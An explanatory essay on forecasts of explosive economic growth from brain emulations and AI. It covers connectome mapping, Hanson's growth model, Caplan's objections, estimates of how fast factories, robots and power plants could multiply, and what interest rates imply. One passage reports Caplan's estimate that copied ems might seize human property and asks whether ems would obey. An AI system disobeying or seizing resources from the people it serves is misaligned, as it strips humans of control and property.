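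To emulate a brain, researchers would first record the activity of living brains to learn how the cells respond to one another. They would then preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace every cell through the images. This destroys the brain and produces a connectome, a map of the connections between its cells. Finally, software would calculate how signals spread through the map. It could treat each nerve cell (neuron) as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or model the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Nobody knows yet how much detail a faithful copy needs.

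Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of the maps in 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | whole nervous system, several times |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded all the neurons of any animal at once, and the best roundworm recording covers about half of them.

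*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple firing units built from a map of 172,433 fly neurons and connected to a simulated body through two fixed rules. Without any training, the simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources, compared with 18% when the wiring was shuffled. The map therefore contains much of what produces a fly's behaviour. But of 15 pathways with known functions, only seven passed the test set for them in advance. An odour also activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's learning centre, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly, until the researchers reduced one class of connections to 15% of its strength.

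The start-up Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company's brain model is based on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), notes that the 2024 model takes only the connections and their number from the map of the fly's brain. All the model's neurons have the same firing threshold, because nobody can measure each neuron's threshold. Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, reviewed later fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

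The main obstacle to mapping a human brain is cost. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that checking the map of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, but argues that newer methods could produce the whole map for $100 million in about five years. At the same price per neuron, about $1.40, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion. The essay predicts the first human emulation within a few decades, as does the Allen Institute, a brain research centre.

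Computing power might delay the economic effects for longer than mapping, because a firm needs only one scan of a worker but needs hardware for every copy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 calculations a second. That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for doing the same work as a brain, perhaps because copying a brain cell by cell is inefficient. At the hardware prices Erdil and Besiroglu used, the hardware for one em would cost $150 million. If prices halve every two and a half years, that would fall to $150,000 in 25 years.

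### A trained worker for the price of a computer

Training a human surgeon takes more than a decade. With ems, a hospital can train one surgeon and copy it. The supply of skilled workers then grows as fast as factories can build computers, while a human population grows by only about 1% a year.

Copying also pushes down wages. Suppose an em accountant's hardware and electricity cost $10,000 a year. Firms profit from making another copy as long as it earns more than that, so they keep copying until the wage falls to about $10,000. When hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls further. Human accountants have to accept the same wage, which may not cover food and rent. Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about farmers two centuries ago, with children in place of copies.

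Subsistence wages are compatible with very fast growth. Cheap workers make every factory and power plant more profitable, so owners build more of them. An essay in Angle Journal (2015) adds that most of the activity would crowd into a few dense cities.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson first worked this out with equations in 1998. His announcement of the paper, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), says that it covers both uploads, an older word for ems, and AI. Later authors usually date the paper itself, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, to 2001. It starts from a standard production equation:

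Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

Here L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. A is general technology, which Hanson assumes improves by 1% a year whatever else happens. He also assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year.

At first, machines that can do people's jobs cost too much for anyone to build. Investors put money into computers and other capital until each earns the going return, which Hanson holds constant. Growth then settles at

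(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and output doubles every 16 years. Once a machine worker costs less than a person, firms can buy labour at the price of a computer. Labour's exponent of 0.25 moves over to join the 0.02, and human population growth drops out:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

This is a continuous rate, equivalent to 57% over a full year, and it doubles output every 18 months.

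Growth rises tenfold for two reasons. The divisor halves, because one more input is now accumulable, and the top line becomes five times as large, because falling computer prices now apply to more than a quarter of production. The second effect depends entirely on how fast computers get cheaper. Putting other rates into Hanson's equations gives:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
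|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% | 23 months |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

In Hanson's model, if computers stopped getting cheaper, machine workers would raise growth by only about one and a half percentage points. Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workforce, by contrast, grows by 30% a year with no new technology. The results differ because the models assume different returns to scale. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every worker, factory and computer raises output by only 71%, and growth from accumulation alone eventually dies out. He chose exponents this low to keep the estimate conservative.

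Hanson also assumes that equipment appears instantly and never wears out, which is less conservative. In this kind of model, though, wear and delays lower the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

After the switch, a worker's wage falls along with computer prices, halving every two years. The number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year, faster than output, so output per worker falls.

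In one of Hanson's variations, customers insist on people for some services, so human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with output. The slowdown is mild partly because this kind of equation fixes the elasticity of substitution at one. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, Baumol's cost disease would eventually limit growth to the pace at which people can supply those services.

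Another version ranks jobs by the size of people's advantage over machines, and machines take over the jobs one by one from the bottom. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year.

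In the most explosive version, technology improves with production experience. Moving less than 4% of labour's exponent to computers then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. This is hard to believe because, by Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines take over that share of people's remaining tasks about every two years, yet growth has not changed. Hanson relied on the version without this learning effect.

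### Where the month comes from

The book's figure of one month is much faster than anything in the paper's main case. The paper does report that raising the three exponents by 20%, while lowering the growth of general technology so that the economy still starts at 4.3%, cuts the doubling time to under six months. Continuing the same exercise gives:

| Exponents add up to | Doubling time with machine workers |
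|---|---|
| 0.77 (main case) | 18 months |
| 0.92 | 5.5 months |
| 0.95 | 3.5 months |
| 0.986 | 1 month |
| 1 or more | no steady rate, growth keeps accelerating |

With Trammell and Korinek's exponent of 0.95, output would therefore double every three or four months. The model can also produce a doubling time of one month, but only with exponents that no one could distinguish from 0.95 or 1 by measurement. It supports the claim that growth would be much faster than now, but gives little indication of how much faster.

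Hanson bases the one-month figure on two other estimates, which Caplan's review for Econlib quotes. The first assumes that growth will speed up by as much as it did between past eras, which gives a doubling time of a week to a month. The second is based on how long present manufacturing equipment would take to make a copy of itself, which gives a few weeks to a few months. Hanson then says he will "choose an economic doubling time of 1 month" for the rest of the book.

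The two estimates overlap at around a month, but the manufacturing estimate deserves more weight because it concerns things an em economy would have to do. The estimate from past eras depends on very few transitions and uses no information about ems. The manufacturing estimate still describes what machines could do with unlimited skilled labour and no shortage of materials, so it is better read as a limit on how fast the economy could grow than as a forecast.

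Hanson expects output to double every month, at a constant growth rate. Some accounts of the book misstate this, such as Economic Rockstar's podcast page *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em*, which describes growth itself as doubling every month.

### Twelve to twenty-four doublings

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. If output doubled every month, it would rise about 4,000-fold in one year and 17 million-fold in two. Total growth therefore depends heavily on both the length of the era and the doubling time. If output doubled every three months instead, it would rise 256-fold in two years.

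Growth would seem slow to most of the ems working in this economy. An em's speed depends on how much hardware it has, and Hanson discusses speeds up to a thousand times that of a person. At that speed, an em would experience 83 years in a calendar month. An economy that doubles in 83 years grows by 0.8% a year, more slowly than ours. A two-year era would feel like 2,000 years to such an em.

Ems might therefore be reluctant to save. They would earn less than 1% for each year they experience, so an em as impatient as most people would probably rather spend. Much of the investment would have to come from slower ems, or from people, who would experience the same return as a doubling of their money every month.

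When a reader commenting on Caplan's review asked what the ems would be producing and why, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. GDP counts only final goods, so measured GDP depends on whether statisticians treat ems as people or as equipment. Suppose that out of every $100 of output, $30 pays for running existing ems, $60 for new computers and factories, and $10 for goods that humans consume. If ems are treated as people, the $30 is household consumption and GDP is $100. If they are treated as equipment, the $30 is a cost of production, like the electricity in a steelworks, and GDP is $70.

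The growth rate is the same in both cases as long as the proportions stay the same. Output per human would rise sharply, but output averaged over all workers would fall, as in Hanson's model. Even counting the workers would be difficult, because most ems are temporary copies deleted after a short task, according to a chapter summary of *The Age of Em*.

For ordinary people, nearly everything would depend on what they owned when the era began. If a person's $10,000 of shares kept pace with the economy, they would be worth $41 million after twelve doublings. They would still be worth $410,000 if the person's share of the economy had fallen by 99%. Someone without savings would get nothing from this growth and could no longer earn a living, except in jobs where customers insist on a human. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of capital, but nothing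 in the model ensures that they keep that share or that it is spread among them.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, from zoning laws to shortages of raw materials and suitable land. If ems turned out to be bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In a separate Econlib summary of his views, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

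Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. His forecast is about what happens after such obstacles are overcome. He adds that the first city or country to remove them might quickly dominate the world, which is a strong reason to do so.

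In a rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since larger and faster changes run into more of them. This is his best point. A planning dispute that takes six months to settle holds back little growth in an economy growing at 3% a year, but in Hanson's economy output would otherwise have grown 64-fold in that time.

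Some bottlenecks would hurt Hanson's case more than others. Fast ems would experience decades in each calendar month, so design, negotiation and even politics among them need not take long on the calendar. Delays caused by human officials, chemical processes or moving heavy materials would not shrink in the same way. A government that welcomed ems could remove some of the official delays. If its em economy started at a thousandth of world output and doubled every month, it would match the rest of the world after ten months, but it would soon need more ore and energy than the country's own territory supplied.

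Caplan also allows a 1% chance that ems will appear within a century, but puts the chance that they would then make output double monthly at one in a million at most. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs overwhelming evidence, and that Hanson has applied growth theory to a situation it was never meant for. He guesses that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

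He is probably right about his colleagues. When Karger and colleagues asked economists about AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the median respondent saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% a year in the late 2040s. But his one-in-a-million estimate is far too confident, given how little anyone knows about economies with copyable workers, and he offers no calculation to support it. He has even less reason to doubt that the growth rate could double to 6% a year. Bottlenecks are a good argument against output doubling every month, but a poor one against 6% growth. World output grew by almost 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, though with technology that already existed elsewhere.

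The two also disagreed about what ems would be like. Caplan expects firms to copy the most docile, "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, which he thinks would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson replied that low wages and high growth follow from how easily ems can multiply, whatever their personalities. This seems right for the growth forecast, because a slave's owner and an employer of free ems would both keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost.

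What people receive depends more on who owns the ems and whether the ems obey. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one calendar year is about 40%. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years and ems run at a thousand times human speed, there would be 40 generations a year, and the chance would be 18%. Hanson had only called it a "reasonable hope" that people would become the retirees of the em economy. He replied that he could offer few guarantees even for the year or two the era lasts, and could say little about what would follow.

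### What applies to other kinds of AI

In Hanson's equations, any machine that can do a worker's job and costs no more than the hardware it runs on would have the same effects on wages and growth as a brain emulation. The model therefore also applies to the kind of AI that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, with the same weaknesses, particularly its dependence on computer prices and on the sum of the exponents.

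By definition, an em can do every mental task the original person could, including those that depend on experience nobody has recorded. Firms could therefore replace a whole worker at once, with no mental tasks left over to hold back output. Other AI may lack this advantage, since systems so far are much better at some tasks than at others and people still have to fill the gaps. With either technology, physical work would need robots.

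Other kinds of AI can be built without first scanning a brain, and they may need far less computing power than a cell-by-cell copy of one. The results about experienced time and about ems as consumers with human needs apply only to ems, or are at least much less certain for other AI.

Some readers objected that if ems came first, other AI would follow within hours and make the em era irrelevant. Hanson agreed in a post on Overcoming Bias that ems would bring such AI sooner by speeding up the whole economy, but he expected diminishing returns from adding researchers. He also doubted that impressive demonstrations meant full AI was only a decade or two away.

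Hanson's dates have changed much more than his growth rates. In the 1998 paper he cited his own extrapolation from past eras. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, when world output was in fact still growing at about 3% a year. In the book he allowed perhaps a century for cheap ems to arrive. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique of his later views, quotes him as expecting the next transition within a few centuries, after which the economy would double every few months or faster. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast attributes such long timelines to his extrapolating from how much of the economy machines have automated so far, and rejects the method because AI's share is still too small to show a trend.

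## How fast factories, robots and power plants could multiply

Output can double every month, as Hanson predicts, only if factories, power plants and computers can reproduce themselves about that quickly. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine how fast they could do so once AI can do all the thinking in an economy. They expect output to rise about tenfold while people still do the physical work under AI direction. They then expect robots to take over that work and double in number about once a year. Eventually, machines built on the scale of atoms might double in number within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar call their research note rough. The one-year figure has the best support because it starts from a ratio that statisticians already measure.

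### What equipment must yield

Suppose equipment worth one dollar produces v dollars of new equipment a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If its owners put all the new equipment to work at once, the stock grows at the continuous rate v, and

doubling time = ln 2 / v

In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital (buildings and machines) to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought, or $0.48 per dollar of capital. Davidson and Hadshar divide $5.4 trillion by $2.6 trillion to get a doubling time of about two years. This assumes that new capital sits idle until the whole stock has doubled. If new capital is put to work immediately, the doubling time is 1.4 years, or 1.8 years if a tenth of the stock wears out annually.

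| Case | New equipment a year per dollar of equipment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment growing by 2% a year, as in a typical rich economy | $0.02 | 35 years |
| Growth of 30% a year | $0.26 | 2.6 years |
| US manufacturing, all output reinvested, 10% wear | $0.38 | 1.8 years |
| Doubling every year | $0.69 | 1 year |
| Doubling every month | $8.30 | 1 month |

American factories already yield enough to support growth of 30% a year. Doubling every year would take nearly twice their present yield, and doubling every month would take about 22 times as much. Actual growth is much slower because people consume most of what they produce, and because extra factories would have no workers.

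The manufacturing figure leaves out the cost of human labour, which Davidson and Hadshar put at roughly half the cost of making equipment. They expect running factories day and night to make up for this. They also think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

### Better-run factories, then robots

While people still do the physical work, AI could watch them through cameras and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double each worker's output, that better-run firms would triple output again, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would add another factor of two. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the combined rise, roughly tenfold, would happen within a few years.

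The tenfold estimate is probably much too high. Under the standard production equation, twice as many workers with the same machines produce only about 60% more. The tripling assumes that AI could bring average firms up to the level of the best. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is more cautious in part 3 of the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He cites research that attributes about a third of the gap between factories to things AI could improve, such as management and training. Closing that third would raise the average factory's output by roughly 12%. These two changes reduce the tenfold rise to less than fourfold.

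Davidson and Hadshar also calculate the payback time for the robots that follow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They then lengthen this estimate, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory normally spreads its cost over ten years of production but the number of robots doubles every year, each robot has to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Allowing for this and for the expense of building quickly, they estimate one to two years. Cheap AI labour in robot design and management brings the estimate back to about a year, although they give "a few years" at the end of their appendix.

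Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. This calculation is weak because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which abundant robots would push down. It also leaves out most of what robots need to make more robots. In Binder's own model, the economy takes about a year to double because the robots also need steel, machine tools and electricity.

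### Counting the whole supply chain

That model, in part 1 of the series, uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Making machinery takes steel, making steel takes ore and electricity, and generating electricity takes machinery. Binder combines the tables for 398 American industries with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots and computers replaced workers.

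The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a restriction to the row above it.

| Assumption | Continuous operation with maintenance stops | Continuous operation without any stops |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| New buildings take six months to become useful, machines one month | 14 months | 9 months |
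| People consume a little under half of net output | 26 months | 15 months |

The result is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison of factory output with equipment.

No country has the mix of industries that this growth requires. Machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years (19% growth a year) and double again in another two (41% a year). Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

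Binder's figures also measure physical output instead of GDP. If machines became extremely cheap, they would make up a shrinking share of spending, so GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of machines. An annual doubling of physical output is therefore a weaker claim than an annual doubling of GDP.

Binder also considers faster methods that need no new technology. Robot factories could do without offices and driver's cabs, and could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If robots make labour cheap, factories could also return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that the maximum growth rate was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017, because firms have since replaced workers with large amounts of equipment. Together, these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. The estimates of how much equipment firms could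 save by making it less durable came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

### Building times and past booms

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Chip factories usually take two years or more, and nuclear power stations more than five. The AI company xAI fitted out its first large data centre in about four months in 2024, but it used an existing factory building. Some products are also slow to make. A large power transformer takes three months, an airliner's frame nine to twelve months, and an advanced computer chip about 90 days.

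Some products have multiplied quickly:

| What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American aircraft production, 1940–1943 | 13 months |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars during their booms | about 2 years |
| American GDP, 1941–1943 | about 4 years |
| China's GDP in its fastest years (15%) | 5 years |
| Robots in use worldwide, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| China's GDP over decades (10%) | 7 years |

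American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 86,000 in 1943, partly by converting car plants and hiring people new to factory work. A single industry can double in a year by drawing workers and machines from the rest of the economy, but a whole economy can't do this because it has no other industries to draw from. These records show that managers can organise very rapid expansion, but they are much weaker evidence about whether every industry could expand that fast at once.

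By 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, but prices are falling quickly. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, faster than the 15% to 20% forecast earlier. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

### Why delays matter more at high speed

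If new equipment starts work only after a delay, the equipment in use today is what factories produced some time ago, when there were fewer of them. The growth rate then has to satisfy

growth = v · e^(−growth × delay)

| Average delay | Doubling time if v allows one year | Doubling time if v allows one month |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 12.7 months | 1.6 months |
| 3 months | 13.9 months | 2.4 months |
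| 6 months | 15.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 year | 18.7 months | 5.1 months |

The average delay is about half the building time, since builders use some of the materials only near the end. A factory that takes six months to build therefore has an average delay of three months, which hardly affects an economy that doubles every year. But an economy that doubled every month would double three times during that delay, so its equipment would have to yield eight times as much as without the delay, or about $67 a year per dollar.

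Chips could be a particular problem. In the comments on part 1, a reader argued that advanced chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it might hold back everything else. Binder answered that chips are a small part of all the equipment an economy needs, and that firms could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He acknowledged that he had not studied the industry in detail and that his broad categories could hide a shortage. His answer is stronger for yearly doubling than for monthly doubling, because with monthly doubling, chips that take 90 days to make would have to supply an economy eight times as large as when their production began.

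### From a year to a month

Getting from yearly to monthly doubling requires equipment that is much cheaper to make, because each halving of cost doubles the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar rely on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as production grows. In the industries they looked at, production usually had to double between one and ten times for costs to halve. For robots they expect one to five doublings, with a middle value of three based on the whole economy.

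For the doubling time to shrink from twelve months to one, the stock of robots would have to grow 12-fold if costs halve with every doubling, 1,700-fold if they halve with every three doublings, and 250,000-fold if they halve with every five. Growing 1,700-fold would take about four years.

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that doubling times could fall to days or hours before robots ran out of energy. Their most optimistic experience curve gives a doubling time of less than a second, which mainly shows that such curves cannot continue indefinitely. They start from the 100,000 humanoids built so far and estimate that there is enough energy for a billion times as many. But steel mills and power stations are already numerous, and industry has had more than a century to learn how to build them. If all equipment could grow only 550-fold, roughly what their energy limit allows at today's efficiency,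 the middle curve would cut the doubling time to about six weeks and the slowest to about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that equipment with a worse experience curve could slow the growth of the rest.

The slow experiments that Clancy and Trammell describe would not stop an economy from doubling every year with existing technology, but they could keep costs from falling fast enough for growth to speed up.

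Energy payback time limits how fast power plants can multiply. It is how long a plant takes to generate the energy that went into making it. Today's solar panels take about a year, so if they supplied all the energy for making more panels, their output could not double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else were needed. To double in one month, a better design would need a payback time under 44 days.

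In part 4 of the series, Binder designs a solar power system for rapid copying, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After he adds the factories and production delays, the shortest possible doubling time is nine to 23 days, depending on the design. The panels use perovskite, which nobody yet makes into solar cells on such a scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use, though Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium and that seawater could supply iodine. He leaves open whether robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, could multiply as quickly as panels.

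### Flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on animals. A female fruit fly can lay 100 eggs a day, and an egg takes about a week to become an adult. Two flies can therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. In good conditions, a rat population doubles in about six weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar set them aside as perhaps too simple to build a modern economy.

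The comparison with flies shows that the laws of physics allow a complicated machine with a brain to copy itself in days. It doesn't show how likely engineers are to build one that is also useful. Flies eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an industrial system has to smelt metal and make its own power lines and chips. Davidson and Hadshar point out that nobody can load software into a fly's brain, so people could not direct flies to build anything. There is also no known path of gradual improvements from a car factory to something that reproduces like a fly.

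Smaller machines, like smaller animals, generally take less time to build. An engineer commenting on part 3 estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller. He noted that ovens and electric motors do not get faster when made smaller.

Binder's calculations depend less on biology, but they also describe what an economy could do after full automation. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on a forum wrote that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

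### Limits on speed and limits on size

Construction delays and energy payback times limit how fast an economy of any size can grow, while a fixed supply of land or sunlight limits how large it can get. Limits on size also matter for a growth forecast because a fast-growing economy soon reaches them. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Growing 30-fold would take the world economy about a century at today's rate, five years if output doubled every year, and five months if it doubled every month.

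**Land.** Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the world's habitable land. If land use must rise in proportion to output, output can grow about 67-fold before running out of habitable land. It would reach that limit in 16 years at 30% annual growth, or in about six months if it doubled monthly. Taller buildings and solar panels in deserts would provide more room.

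**Energy and waste heat.** Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each use as much energy as a human body. That is about 10,000 terawatts, or some 550 times what the world uses now. Nuclear plants could in principle supply more, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Releasing 10,000 terawatts from nuclear plants would warm the planet by roughly 5°C, according to a simple calculation that ignores climate feedbacks. Solar panels add less heat because much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. Energy therefore limits the economy on Earth to about nine more doublings, unless each unit of output needs less energy than it does now.

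Energy also affects the growth rate, because some power plants take more equipment to build than others. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would nearly exhaust the world's oil. Replacing fossil fuels would lengthen his estimated doubling time from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. He agrees with a reader that four hours is not enough, so the solar figure is too low.

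Minerals mostly make growth more expensive. Iron and aluminium are abundant, but copper is scarcer. The average copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Binder calculates that an economy ten times the present size would have to mine ore containing 0.15% copper, using more than three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires have to be thicker. Binder finds that poorer ores barely lower the growth rate over the first few doublings, because mining is only about 1% of output.

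Davidson and Hadshar expect substitution to solve shortages because shortages have never capped economic growth. But past economies had decades to find substitutes and open new mines. An economy doubling every year would have much less time, even if AI did the engineering.

Erdil and Besiroglu agree that resources must eventually stop growth, and ask whether this would happen before growth reached 30% a year. They start with a rough estimate from history. Economic growth has become about 30 times faster since the early agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slowdown in population growth. From this they infer a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold, though the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event.

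They then lower the figure to between 10% and 33%, because land and energy leave room for many years of growth at 30%, and because the rush to replace human workers with AI could by itself produce explosive growth for a while. They add that China has grown 15% in a single year, so equipment would only have to accumulate twice as fast as it has before, and AI would help. But China had foreign technology to copy and farm workers to move into factories, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest. Still, the evidence on equipment supports their conclusion about 30% growth, since American manufacturing already yields more than that rate requires. It supports monthly doubling much less, because that would need far higher yields and much shorter delays than any industrial economy has achieved.

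## What long-term interest rates imply about expected growth

Calculations about factories and power plants show how fast an economy could grow, but not whether anyone expects it to. People who lend money for decades have a reason to form a view about future growth, because repayment matters less to them if they will be much richer by then. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed inferring investors' expectations from long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. The United States sells bonds called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which pay a real rate directly because the amount owed on them rises with consumer prices.

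### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Suppose a couple expect their income to triple within ten years. They have little reason to save for that time, since an extra $1,000 will matter less to them then than it does now. They would rather borrow and repay the loan when they are richer. If everyone expects the same, there are many would-be borrowers and few lenders. A whole economy cannot spend the next decade's output today, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to wait. Economists summarise this as

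r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is growth in consumption per person. ρ (rho) is impatience, the return people would require to delay consumption if they weren't getting richer. θ (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When θ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2.5% a year gives a real interest rate of 3.5%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

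Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save as a precaution. The reduction is half of θ² times the variance of growth. News about AI that raised expected growth but also made growth much less certain could therefore leave interest rates unchanged or even reduce them.

The prospect of human extinction raises rates, because people save less when they may not live to use the savings. In the formula, a 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to ρ. Chow and colleagues cite supporting evidence from individuals, including a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. A disaster that left survivors could lower rates, since a safe bond would be most valuable to people who had lost their other wealth.

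### What a small chance of explosive growth does to a 30-year yield

A 10% chance of 30% growth raises the yield on a long-term bond by much less than the average growth rate might suggest. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, and suppose there is a 90% chance that growth stays at 2.5% throughout and a 10% chance that it jumps to 30% for the last ten years. If it jumps, people end up about 11 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, so the payment is worth an eleventh as much to them. This possibility lowers the bond's price today by about 9%, which raises its yield over the 30 years by only 0.3 percentage points. Averaging the two growth rates gives 5.25%, which might suggest a real interest rate of 6.25%, but that is far too high for a long-term bond.

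| Chance | Rise in the yield from 30% growth in the last ten years | Rise in the yield from extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 100% | 8.5 points | nobody would lend |

The two columns are similar because the payment would be worth almost nothing to people who had become extremely rich, and nothing to people who had died. Even faster growth would not change the first column much, since a 10% chance of it can remove at most 10% of the bond's value. Actual TIPS also pay interest before maturity, so their yields would change somewhat less.

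### How closely growth and interest rates have moved together

In their original January 2023 blog post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Their later paper tests whether expected growth raises rates. Most earlier studies subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, based on past inflation, from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain and about a dozen other countries. For a wider set of 89 countries, they subtract professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. They also adjust for the risk that a government will not repay.

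When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If θ is 0.53, growth of 30% would bring a real interest rate of 17% instead of 31%, which is still extraordinary. But applying the estimate to 30% growth is a large extrapolation. When comparing consecutive surveys, Chow and colleagues excluded cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a point.

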